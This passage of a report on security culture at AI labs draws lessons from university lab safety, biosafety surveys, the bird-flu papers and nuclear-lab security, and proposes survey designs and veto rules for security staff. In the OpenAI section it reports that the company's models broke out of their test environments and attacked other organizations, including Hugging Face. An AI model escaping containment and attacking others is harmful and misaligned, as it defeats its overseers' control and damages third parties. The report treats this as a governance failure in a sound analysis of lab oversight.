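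Each answer scores from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and the assessor converts the total to a percentage. Up to 40% is red, 41–60% is yellow, and anything higher is green. "Not applicable" and "I don't know" share a single box, which scores zero. In the draft's worked example, an imaginary respondent chooses that box twice and scores 57 out of 100 on management systems, which is yellow. Without those two questions, the score would be 57 out of 90, or 63%, which is green. The bands are also generous, since a respondent who neither agrees nor disagrees with anything scores 60%, just short of green. An AI lab should count "I don't know" separately so that managers can see if, for example, a third of engineers do not know how to report a suspicious colleague.

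The working group treats the scores as only a start. It advises assessors to compare them with records, observe people at work, hold focus groups and interviews, and break the results down by job. It recommends experienced assessors, helped by specialists in psychology and organizational behavior. Combining these methods is more valuable than the scoring, because each method can expose errors in the others. An interviewer may learn that staff understood a question differently from its author, and an observer may see a workaround so familiar that nobody thought to mention it.

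### Asking about deliberate misuse

One recent survey comes closer to security. In early 2022, Greene, Relman and Palmer asked life scientists at a prestigious American university how often they considered a risk in their own laboratory, and how often a typical scientist in their field should (*Unmet Expectations*, 2025). The comparison measures people against a standard they chose themselves, so the result does not depend on an outsider's idea of good behavior.

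To keep the survey short, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one set of questions. Among graduate students, postdocs and staff, 4 of 19 met their own standard for considering accidents, but 1 of 24 did so for deliberate misuse of laboratory materials. Among faculty, the figures were 3 of 6 and 1 of 7. Non-faculty most often answered that they had never, or almost never, considered deliberate misuse. Yet 82% of the participants asked about misuse agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it. About 70% reported training on accidents, and 13% on misuse.

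These are small numbers from one university, and most participants worked with fairly harmless organisms, so it may have been sensible for them to think about misuse only rarely. The method is still worth copying. If engineers at an AI lab say that a typical colleague should think about theft before every large file transfer, but admit that they almost never do, their managers need to find out why they don't act on that belief, rather than persuade them that theft matters. Greene and colleagues also identify a weakness in their own questions, which measured frequency by the calendar ("once per month"), and suggest tying such questions to events instead, such as hiring someone or starting a new project.

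### What surveys cannot tell

People report behaving better than they do. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, criticize the field for relying entirely on self-reports. They found no study that tested whether scientists with better attitudes behaved more safely. In one small Canadian study they discuss, 88% of participants called safety a high priority in their laboratory, but only 40% said they wore protective equipment whenever they worked. Even 40% may be too high, because participants would have known which answer was expected.

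The same doubt applies to newer results. *Knowledge and self-reported practice of laboratory biosafety among medical laboratory professionals* (October 2026) surveyed 164 hospital laboratory workers in Mogadishu, and 98% said they wore a laboratory coat while working. They may well do so, but an observer could have checked this in an afternoon.

#### The people who do not answer

Suppose the 400-person lab asks its staff whether they would report a security lapse. Only 30% answer, and 80% of those say yes. The managers announce that four in five employees would report a lapse, but only 96 people have said they would. Even if every reply was honest, the true share could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 280 employees who didn't answer would report a lapse, to 94%, if all of them would.

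The width of the range equals the share of people who did not answer. With a 90% response rate and the same 80% saying yes, the true share would lie between 72% and 82%. Sending the questionnaire to more people does not narrow the range if the same proportion ignores it.

Maryland's survey shows how easily an organization can overlook this. The university estimated that 4–7% of its laboratory researchers took part, but gave a margin of error of 7%, which would be about right if the 224 respondents had been chosen at random. They weren't. Even if 7% took part, the finding that 87% of respondents felt able to report without fear is consistent with a true share of anywhere from 6% to 99%, depending on the researchers who didn't respond. The international survey has a similar problem, because its organizers emailed scientists registered on Nature's website and asked research leaders to pass the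 survey on to their staff.

A lab can narrow the range by following up with a few of the people who did not answer. Suppose it picks 40 of the 280 at random and persuades all of them to talk to an outside interviewer. If half say they would report a lapse, the best estimate for the whole staff falls to 59%, give or take about 10 points. Those 40 may be less frank in person than on an anonymous form, but the lab still learns much more than it would by emailing everyone another reminder.

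A survey that gets few responses can also produce a useful finding. *Surveying the Safety Culture of Academic Laboratories* (Faulconer, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) reports that the private university it studied had no complete list of who ran its laboratories. The researchers contacted 42 administrators, who identified 52 people, and eight of those answered. Eight responses reveal little about a university's culture, but the missing list is a serious problem in itself. An AI lab that tried to survey everyone who can read its model weights could find that it has no complete list either.

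### What is known about AI labs

Neither the labs nor outside researchers appear to have published a survey of security culture among the staff of any leading AI company. The nearest published data are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of experts grade nine companies. Its questionnaire has 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies, and five companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The companies fill in the questionnaire themselves, so it is another case of leaders assessing their own organizations.

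The index grades each company's reporting culture and whistleblowing record as well as its written policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the index concludes that the company undermined it by suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, is conducting an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, using a questionnaire it wrote with Coventry University. The questions cover employees' awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up and how companies handle the concerns employees raise. AIWI promises a report but does not appear to have released any results. The results will probably show more about willingness to speak up than about how staff handle sensitive files.

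The remaining evidence is thinner. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a study in which AI workers kept concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen sources, but people who talk to a reporter are not a cross-section of a company, and their fears were about what the models might do rather than about security. On security, The Washington Times (2024) reported one source's impression that Google DeepMind seemed more focused on protecting research than academics were. None of this evidence is enough to compare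 two labs or to show how one lab has changed over a year.

### A design for an AI lab

The lab should start with about 20 interviews across ranks and teams, run by someone outside the security department. The interviewer should find out which rules people work around and what they call the workarounds, so that the questionnaire can use their words. An observer can then spend a few days with two or three teams that handle model weights.

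The questionnaire should ask about recent events wherever possible. The biosafety framework has respondents agree or disagree that "I do/would/will report" unusual behavior, which combines habit with intention, so someone who has never reported anything can truthfully agree. "What did you do the last time you noticed a lapse?" is harder to answer with an intention alone. Each question also needs a record to check the answers against.

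| Question for staff | Record to compare |
|---|---|
| During your last project, did anyone on the team keep restricted files in an unapproved place? | Scans of laptops and shared storage |
| What did you do the last time someone followed you through a restricted door? | Tests in which an unfamiliar colleague tries to follow people in |
| Do you still have access that you no longer need? | Share of permissions that nobody has used for 90 days |
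| The last time you made a security mistake, did you report it? | Lapses that staff reported, against those the security team found first |
| Has your team lead ever delayed work to fix a security problem? | Overdue fixes and requested exceptions to the rules, by team |

Team leads should answer the same questions about their teams, as Maryland's principal investigators did. They should also predict their staff's answers before seeing the results. A lead who expects that 90% of staff reported their mistakes and finds that 50% did will learn more from the difference than from a lecture on culture.

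Gillum and Vogel (2026), in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, also note that incident reports often omit near misses and do not reflect actual risk. A team may have no recorded lapses because it is careful or because nobody is watching it. The biosafety professionals they consulted described softening, delaying or withholding concerns when they could lose influence by speaking up. Surveys of CDC staff and of biosafety officers have also covered reporting. An AI lab should therefore survey its security staff as a separate group and ask which concerns they no longer raise.

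#### Protecting the people who answer

Anonymity is harder to provide in a lab with strong security, because software used to detect theft can also record who opens a survey. AIWI tells respondents to use a personal device and a private network. It checks that they work at AI labs partly by asking trivia that only insiders would know. But AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its page, while saying elsewhere on the page that it monitors metadata on survey completion to catch fake responses. The monitoring is reasonable, but careful engineers will notice the contradiction, and some will leave without responding.

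An outside organization should run the survey and keep the individual answers. It can issue one-time codes and record who has finished in a separate file, so that it can remind people who haven't finished without linking names to answers. Greene and colleagues similarly collected email addresses for gift cards on a second form that nobody could connect to the survey. They also gave every participant a link for reporting safety concerns, so that people could raise urgent problems outside the survey.

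The lab should ask respondents for their rank and team but not their age, nationality or length of service, which together can identify a person. It should publish no result for a group smaller than about ten, and no pair of results that readers could subtract to get the answers of a smaller group. If the lab publishes one result for the 12 people on a team who answered and another for the 11 of them who are engineers, readers can work out what the twelfth person said. Managers should compare answers with security logs only by team, and should promise in writing not to try to find out who gave any answer.

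The answers also need protection from theft, since a list of teams that share passwords would help an intruder choose a target. The survey should therefore record whether a lapse happened but not which server it involved. The outside organization should keep the free-text comments, give the lab a summary, and delete the originals on an agreed date.

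## Giving security staff authority over senior researchers

Suppose a survey at a 400-person lab reveals that the head of a successful research team keeps copies of model weights on a server the security team never approved. A security engineer writes to ask him to delete them. The company depends on the researcher's results, and he knows the chief executive well and has a deadline in three days. The engineer can cite a policy document, but if the researcher ignores the message, the engineer can only write again or complain to a manager who also needs the researcher's results.

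Universities have long had this problem with principal investigators. A safety officer who ranks below a professor cannot penalize the professor for ignoring a rule, and may rely on the professor's goodwill even to learn what happens in the laboratory. The professor's superiors could step in, but they want the grants and prestige that the professor brings.

### A clean record and 3,000 violations

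In *Governing the gap* (2011), Huising and Silbey give the fullest account of how safety staff cope. From 2001 to 2007, they and a team of ethnographers studied an American research university they call Eastern University. They sat in on meetings, worked in laboratories and followed more than 30 questions about the rules from first query to answer.

Eastern had over 500 laboratories and, until 1999, a record free of spills, toxic emissions and radioactive leaks. Its specialists in radiation, biosafety and chemicals had largely managed themselves since the Second World War. Then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected the campus for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations of laws on waste, air and water. The agency and the university considered all but one minor. The agency's main complaint was that nobody could tell who was responsible for what. Some laboratories had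 never had an accident but could not show what they did to prevent one. An AI lab that has never detected a theft may likewise be unable to show what it does to prevent one.

Eastern's safety staff had expected the inspection but could not convince the administrators just below the top that it mattered. Afterwards, facing a fine and public embarrassment, the university accepted a consent decree, a binding settlement in which it admitted no wrongdoing. It promised to design a management system within five years and share it publicly. Under this system, the university would monitor itself through defined roles, training, checklists and inspections. Scientists, rather than safety staff, became formally responsible for following the rules. Each department also hired or shared a coordinator, who inspected laboratories and persuaded researchers to fix problems.

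The coordinators had worked in laboratories but had no advanced training in the hazards. Most of the specialists regarded them as unqualified subordinates, ignored them as much as possible, and expected the new system to pass like earlier management fads ("we just need to duck", one said). Department chairs, to whom the coordinators reported, took little interest unless something went wrong. The official checklist covered whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use" but didn't define "stored appropriately" or "not in use".

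A city inspector had more immediate power than the coordinators. City rules required clear corridors, but Eastern's held freezers, centrifuges and bicycles, and the inspector had recently emptied a building until he judged its corridors clear enough. A sudden interruption can ruin an experiment, so anxious scientists begged the coordinators to find out what would satisfy him. The coordinators still could not give orders, but scientists wanted their advice once someone else could stop the research.

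### How the coordinators managed without authority

Huising and Silbey identify four practices that kept laboratories close to compliant, using the example of what scientists may pour down the sink.

The coordinators first compared what the rules required with what they saw people do, which the study calls "narrating the gap". An administrator had set up a weekly meeting where the coordinators could complain about professors in confidence. Within half an hour they were exchanging information instead, and they continued to for several years. They discovered, for instance, that a specialist had told them to sterilize animal waste with bleach but not to pour bleach down the drain.

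They also practiced "inquiring without constraint", which meant asking anyone who might know, regardless of their job. They questioned scientists, facilities workers and safety staff at other universities. One coordinator's spouse told them that a 10% bleach solution was enough to decontaminate blood.

Then they had to reconcile the answers ("integrating pluralistic accounts"). Many scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified whatever they poured down the drain. One old building did have a treatment facility, and a group of buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralized acid. But renovations over forty years had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who moved to another building kept their old habits and taught them to students, so a practice that was legal in one building spread to others that had no treatment.

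The coordinators finally settled on a single rule as a "pragmatic accommodation". A sticker above laboratory sinks now lists 11 categories of substances that may go down the drain, and a contractor collects everything else. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every building and that this one would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators accepted the extra waste because they expected more people to follow a simple rule.

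As with the basement tanks, an AI lab may keep copying weights in a way that was safe on its old computing cluster after moving to a new one that lacks the same protections. A security coordinator attached to each research team could trace such habits better than a central office. But near-compliance is less acceptable for weights than for wastewater, because a thief needs only one unprotected copy. The sticker is still a good model because it is easy to remember and, in some buildings, stricter than the law requires.

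#### What the coordinators needed

Huising and Silbey think these practices depended on three conditions, which may not be enough by themselves. The coordinators knew that the EPA would return to check. They had spare time, because their job description fixed only a few duties, such as inspecting each laboratory twice a year. And their superiors let them decide how to work, consult people outside the university and argue with the heads of the safety office. Security coordinators would also need spare time, because they can't discover problems in the labs if they spend all day approving access requests.

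The EPA lifted the decree in the seventh year. The companion study, *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013), gives reasons to be cautious about that success. Before the final audit, safety staff held a practice audit and deliberately chose the worst performers for interviews, partly to reduce the chance that the real auditors would pick them. The auditors approved the system's design but found that many professors knew little about it. Nobody had planned the coordinators' collaboration. Senior administrators credited a few talented individuals, and a few coordinators never joined in.

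### How professors escaped the consequences

The decree also required Eastern to state what would happen to people who broke the rules. A committee of professors, administrators, lawyers and safety staff spent hundreds of hours on this, and two pages of guidelines grew into a twelve-page document full of qualifications. It classified incidents as minor, moderately serious or very serious. For very serious incidents, the university could suspend a laboratory's research money or close the laboratory.

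In practice, few cases went that far. A facilities coordinator half-jokingly described the process to the committee. A laboratory's safety representative reports a problem to the principal investigator, who says "don't bother me". The representative returns with the department's coordinator and gets the same answer. The department head tries next and also gets the same answer. The case then goes to the department's safety committee, which the facilities coordinator called "all powerful". Huising and Silbey point out that its members were professors who did not want to be bothered either. The head of radiation protection could recall only three cases in more than 25 years that reached the top of the university. In one, the president recommended dismissing a scientist who had deliberately broken rules and admitted it in an email.

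Minor incidents left no written record unless an official inspection found them. Laboratory staff wanted it that way, to protect their research. One committee member objected that somebody could receive oral warnings from five people for the same fault, and nobody would know it was a repeat. An AI lab should therefore log even the lapses it settles with a conversation. Otherwise it won't know when a senior researcher who makes an unapproved copy has done so before.

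The professors could also fairly complain that only a notoriously slow facilities office could repair many of the faults inspectors kept finding, such as broken fume hoods and eyewash stations. An AI researcher who waits three weeks for an approved server will have the same complaint if reprimanded for using an unapproved one.

Huising and Silbey conclude that the system made laboratories safer mainly by surrounding professors with staff who noticed and dealt with problems. It also shielded the professors from responsibility. Security engineers at an AI lab can shield star researchers in the same way by quietly fixing the problems they cause, but the habits that cause those problems will remain.

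### Rank, money and violations

Stories about arrogant professors might reflect a few memorable cases. In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022) looked for a pattern in inspection records from 2006 to 2010 at a large research university in the eastern United States. The records cover 236 laboratories and 5,057 violations, which range from untidiness to faulty fume hoods. The same team inspected a given laboratory each time, using the same form. The researchers measured a principal investigator's status by tenure and power by the research money they managed each year. The average was 6.6 violations.

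| Comparison | Difference in violations | Likelihood of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured against untenured, no adjustments | +2.3 | Under 1% |
| The same, adjusted for laboratory size, publications, department and the investigator's background | +2.9 | Under 5% |
| The same, also adjusted for funding | −0.8 | High |
| Twice as much funding, with the same adjustments | About +0.5 | Under 5% |
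| The same laboratory when its funding ranks in the top 5%, against below the median | +5.6 | Under 1% |

Basbug and colleagues consider the link with tenure confirmed, but it disappears once they take funding into account. Funding therefore seems to be the better predictor, although tenured professors also tend to have more of it. The estimate for laboratories that rose from the bottom half of funding to the top 5% in five years is less certain, because few can have done so and it must rest partly on smaller moves. When they measured funding growth in dollars rather than by rank, the link with violations was weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

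Rich laboratories may also have more that can go wrong. The researchers adjusted for the number of people and publications, but not for floor space or the number of hazardous procedures. Their 105 interviews with safety staff suggest that attitude matters too, though the interviews give only the inspectors' side. Staff described investigators who denied that the rules were relevant, disputed the findings, or delegated the repairs to a student and paid no further attention. One professor reacted to an inspector's emailed findings with "Who is this guy sending me an email". The researchers stress that only a small part of the faculty behaved like this.

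After repeated failures, the university sent a third letter threatening to close the laboratory and notify the federal agencies that funded its research. According to the study, investigators always complied at that point. Yet the study found no record that the university had ever closed a laboratory for safety violations, although it had closed some for financial misconduct and scientific fraud.

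Authority matters most for rules that don't also protect the research. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) reports on 17 months in a bioscience laboratory. Scientists there always followed rules that protected their experiments and their trust in one another as well as people and the environment. They used their own judgment about rules that protected only people or the environment. AI researchers may likewise welcome a control that stops colleagues from corrupting a training run, because it protects their results. A ban on copying weights to a convenient machine does nothing for the research, so the lab will need to enforce it. Silbey wrote or co-wrote all four studies, so they are less independent of one another than they may appear.

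### Two laboratories that inspectors had visited

In January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers and injured an eye when an explosive compound detonated. He and a junior colleague had made about 10 grams of it. Their supervisors had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth, and none of the students investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* looks beyond the two students to the university's structure. Inspectors had frequently found violations in the 118 chemistry laboratories and reported them to the principal investigator and the department chair, but often nobody acted. The safety office could not close a laboratory. It belonged to the facilities department, under the vice president for administration and finance, while professors answered to their chair, dean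 and provost. The chair was also a principal investigator, with research of his own to protect. Some professors thought that inspectors who wrote to the chair were "building a case" against them. Others said they could not "babysit" their students.

After the explosion, Texas Tech moved the safety office under the vice president for research, who controls research policy and the university's internal research funds. The CDC made a similar change after its 2014 lapses, when it gave a laboratory safety chief a direct line to its director. The Chemical Safety Board also wanted Texas Tech to make a single authority responsible for getting repairs done on time. The Department of Homeland Security, which had paid for the research, began requiring safety plans from the universities in its research centers. Texas Tech and its partner universities halted work with explosives until outside experts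 could audit it. The wait lasted four months at Texas Tech and up to ten at the partner universities.

A stronger safety office might not have prevented the explosion, because the university's rules dealt mainly with toxic exposure and the students increased the quantity without telling anyone. The reporting line better explains why nobody corrected known violations.

On October 30, 2008, inspectors at UCLA visited Patrick Harran's laboratory, where Sheharbano Sangji worked. Six days later, the university's chemical safety officer sent Harran 31 findings. About half concerned such things as missing signs, poor labels and packing materials, but the list also included excessive amounts of flammable liquid and people working without lab coats. According to Basbug and colleagues, the safety staff never followed up. Two months after the inspection, Sangji was not wearing a lab coat when a chemical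 that ignites in air spilled onto her sweater.

Prosecutors charged Harran and the university in 2011, in what Nature called the first criminal case over an accident in an American academic laboratory. They dropped the charges against the university in 2012, after it accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory. Harran settled with prosecutors in 2014 and was never convicted. The laboratory was temporary and crowded because the university had not finished his permanent space, so he did not control everything on the list. In 2015, seven years after the fire, his peers were ready to honor him as a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, but the association dropped his nomination after Sangji's family objected.

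Security teams produce similar lists of findings. If a report gives equal space to a missing label and an exposed copy of the weights, a busy researcher may fix only the label and think he has dealt with the report. The few serious findings need a separate notice, a date for a second visit, and someone who can stop the work if the problem is still there.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Universities mostly worry about accidents. The US nuclear weapons laboratories are closer to an AI lab because foreign governments want what they hold, and because their scientists value open exchange. In 1999, after a spy scandal over weapon designs, a Special Investigative Panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board examined the tension between security and scientific freedom. Its report, *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst*, concluded that the Energy Department had guarded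 its secrets badly for two decades.

The scandal had not given security staff much more authority. Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds* (1999) reported that midlevel managers kept a "business as usual" attitude and that foreign nationals in "sensitive countries" could still dial into laboratory networks unmonitored. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Faults Energy Dept. on Security* recounts that the FBI had sent agents about a decade earlier to improve the Energy Department's defenses against spies. The agents left in the early 1990s because the department resisted the measures they considered necessary.

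The panel's report, which the Arms Control Association reprinted in full, said that earlier reforms had failed and that the department was resisting new ones despite heavy political pressure. It recommended moving nuclear weapons work into a new, partly independent organization, and Congress created one, the National Nuclear Security Administration, later that year. But it remained unclear who was responsible for security. In 2002, a panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, still found a "complicated, layered structure" without accountability, according to Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* (2002).

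The 2002 panel wanted laboratory directors to have full responsibility for both science and security, and to control the budgets for both. Directors have the rank to make scientists listen, and they know which rules will obstruct the work. But they are also responsible for meeting research deadlines, and may put those ahead of security. An AI lab that puts its head of research in charge of security takes the same risk.

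### Warnings at OpenAI

AI companies don't grant tenure, but a researcher whom rivals would readily hire is hard to discipline. The public evidence about who prevails in security disputes mostly concerns OpenAI and relies largely on unnamed sources. Reporters are also more likely to hear about warnings that later looked justified.

Some staff raised security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and board even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five unnamed people cited in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from November. The staff argued that foreign governments could learn about the company's technology fairly easily, for instance because anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google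 and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it is among the world's most targeted organizations and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. It said its recent actions showed the security program "identifying risks and responding decisively".

A separate New York Times investigation, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), draws on emails its reporters saw. Two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Independent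 researchers also found flaws that exposed staff messages, and said OpenAI at first ignored their reports. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times (2026), which ran the same article.

Neither report shows that more monitoring would have prevented the attacks. But according to the newspaper, the executives responded to a question about security by citing a release date, without disputing the risk. The two employees had no power to delay the tests.

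Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of OpenAI's safety teams, also took security concerns to the board. In a June 2024 podcast interview, he said he had written an internal memo about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft, and had shared it with some directors after a serious incident. He said the company gave him a warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for leaking, after he had sent outside researchers a planning document that he said contained nothing sensitive. By his account, the company told him that the memo was a major reason for dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his departure and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but his former colleagues saw him lose his job soon after he bypassed his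 managers to raise security concerns.

### The argument that labs cannot slow down

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, has made an argument against giving security staff a veto. He wrote that in such intense competition AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the nation's greatest adversaries. He was describing the leaders' incentives and did not say he approved of them. By this reasoning, a lab that pauses loses customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, and soon has nothing worth stealing. AsiaOne adds that additional security could complicate the huge IPOs that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

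The argument that security sacrifices speed is strongest against long delays that only one company accepts, and much weaker against short ones. Blocking an unapproved copy of the weights may delay a researcher by an afternoon, while rebuilding a data center can take months. Managers who treat both as a sacrifice of speed will refuse protections that cause little delay along with those that cause a lot. Speed is also meant to keep the company ahead of its competitors. If a rival government copies the new model in its first week, the company has spent its money helping a competitor catch up.

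Anthropic's six-week delay in November and a reassignment of staff at OpenAI show that the leading companies can give up some speed. One of Reuters' sources said that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. OpenAI acted only after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that it took an incident to prompt the change after years of warnings had failed. Anthropic's decision is better evidence against the claim that competition rules out delay, though six weeks is a modest delay. Top leadership made both decisions, so neither shows that a security engineer at either company could stop a senior researcher during routine work.

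### Who can stop the work

| Organization | Where safety or security staff sit | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern University | Coordinators report to department chairs | University committees, for very serious incidents |
| Texas Tech before 2010 | Under the vice president for administration and finance | Not the safety office |
| Texas Tech afterwards | Under the vice president for research | The vice president has leverage through research policy and internal funds |
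| OpenAI | An executive who oversees product development leads the effort to secure internal systems | The chief executive or a delegate makes final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, and the board can reverse them |

OpenAI's arrangement resembles the one Texas Tech adopted. The executive, Thibault Sottiaux, has the rank and the engineers to get things done, but also has products to deliver. The Preparedness Framework covers decisions about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and those decisions take time. None of the leading companies' public frameworks appears to specify whether a head of security can halt a file transfer or a training run without first asking the people who want it to continue.

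The 400-person lab could give its security engineers a short list of actions they may block immediately, such as moving weights to an unapproved machine or giving an outside contractor access to them. Pausing a training run, which costs far more, would need approval from the head of security, who should report to the chief executive and be able to speak to the board alone. A researcher could appeal a block to a named executive, who would have to answer within four hours, and the block would stay in place until then. An executive who overruled the security team would have to sign a written reason, which the board would see.

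The lab also needs an equivalent of the third letter. Professors responded when they might lose their laboratory and their grants. At an AI lab the scarce resource is computing power, so a team that ignores repeated findings could lose part of its allocation until it fixes them. The head of research would have to agree to this before any dispute, because he will find it much harder to agree if his best team is the first to face the penalty. Under these rules, the engineer who found the unapproved copies would cut off access to the server before writing to the researcher.

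## Limiting what is published and who inside can see what

The security engineer in the 400-person lab can cut off an unapproved server because managers have decided who may hold model weights. A research-born lab starts with no such decision about its code, notes and unfinished results, because its researchers expect to show them to colleagues and eventually publish them. To keep any of this secret, the lab has to restrict both what researchers share outside the lab and what people inside can open. Biologists have more experience restricting publication, and their best-known attempt failed.

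### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, told a meeting in Malta that he had altered H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, as Epstein recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result with a less dangerous hybrid virus. NIH had funded both projects, and both teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

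US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that others could misuse, to review the manuscripts. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes five and a half weeks of deliberation, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On November 21 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had no legal power over the journals, but they agreed. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* insisted that the government first write a plan for getting the details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

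Nobody produced a workable plan for selective sharing. When the board met again in March 2012, the NIH director told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up quickly. Redaction could also endanger a new agreement under which countries share flu samples, since officials in countries with outbreaks would see the United States as withholding information they needed. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to run the system. The members could now recommend only publishing a paper in full or not publishing it at all.

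The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous mutations. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that health officials could soon use it. Between its two decisions, the board had learned more about the viruses and found that its preferred restriction was impractical, and it is hard to say which counted for more. Several members still thought controlled access would have been best, and the whole board called for a way to provide it. In April, the government accepted the recommendation to publish, The Scientist reported.

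The restriction also came too late. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and Holtcamp notes that it is virtually impossible to control the spread of a manuscript once it is written. In 2007 the board had urged the government to help institutions identify risky projects early, but scientists resisted the extra procedures and little happened. While the board was meeting in March 2012, the government released a policy for reviewing federally funded work at the proposal stage. Epstein points out that this policy would have caught the ferret experiments. A 2013 framework for funding such H5N1 experiments required that researchers expect to share the results broadly, so officials had to decide before the work began whether they could accept the results becoming public.

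An AI lab can copy the timing by deciding how secret a project should be before drafts, slides and chat threads spread. Unlike the virologists' funders, it can also do the work and keep the results unpublished. It pays the researchers, owns the results, and needs no international agreement to share them if everyone who should read them works for the company.

Early review need not burden most researchers. Holtcamp cites two studies in which NIH investigators searched for research that could be misused. Initial screening flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress summaries in one study and 1.6% of 734 project registrations in the other. When reviewers looked more closely at the flagged registrations, they found nothing that someone could readily use to harm the public. An AI lab would flag a larger share because it also has commercial secrets to protect.

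### How the AI labs stopped publishing everything

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI later released the full version. It did so that November, after two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own copy. OpenAI had withheld the weights but described the method, so others with enough computing power could reproduce the result.

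When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method too. Its technical report included test results but omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. A commercial secret loses its value when rivals catch up, but a dangerous method may stay dangerous for years, so the two reasons lead to different policies. Because OpenAI gave both, readers could not tell which details it might eventually publish.

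Google also tightened its policy on releasing AI studies in early 2023, partly out of concern that its published papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Two years later, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that collects accounts of publication practice at the leading labs, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a requirement to convince several staff members before publishing. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), a startup founder doubts that the company would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as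 readily as it once did.

Researchers told the newspaper that the company had also held back work showing Google's models performing poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Neither kind of paper would necessarily help a thief. If researchers see reviewers use security rules to protect the company's image, they have less reason to respect those rules when there is a real secret to protect. The NSABB faced a milder version of this conflict, because NIH had funded the flu research and also managed the board. One member admitted that he had thought about the risk of displeasing his funder, though he said he followed his conscience.

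The available counts show a modest decline in industry's share of AI papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and has since fallen by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) also finds that the share of conference papers with an industry author has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. But these counts would barely change if a company published a hundred papers a year and withheld only the five that explain how it trains its best model. The 2026 paper suggests that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work, or may describe code and data that no longer give the company an advantage.

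Anthropic decides case by case what to publish. Two of its researchers told the essayist that staff are largely free to publish safety work but often decide that writing it up would take too much time. Lack of time may also explain much of the unpublished safety research at other companies, so outsiders can't assume that all of it is being kept secret.

### Why approved researchers could not protect LLaMA

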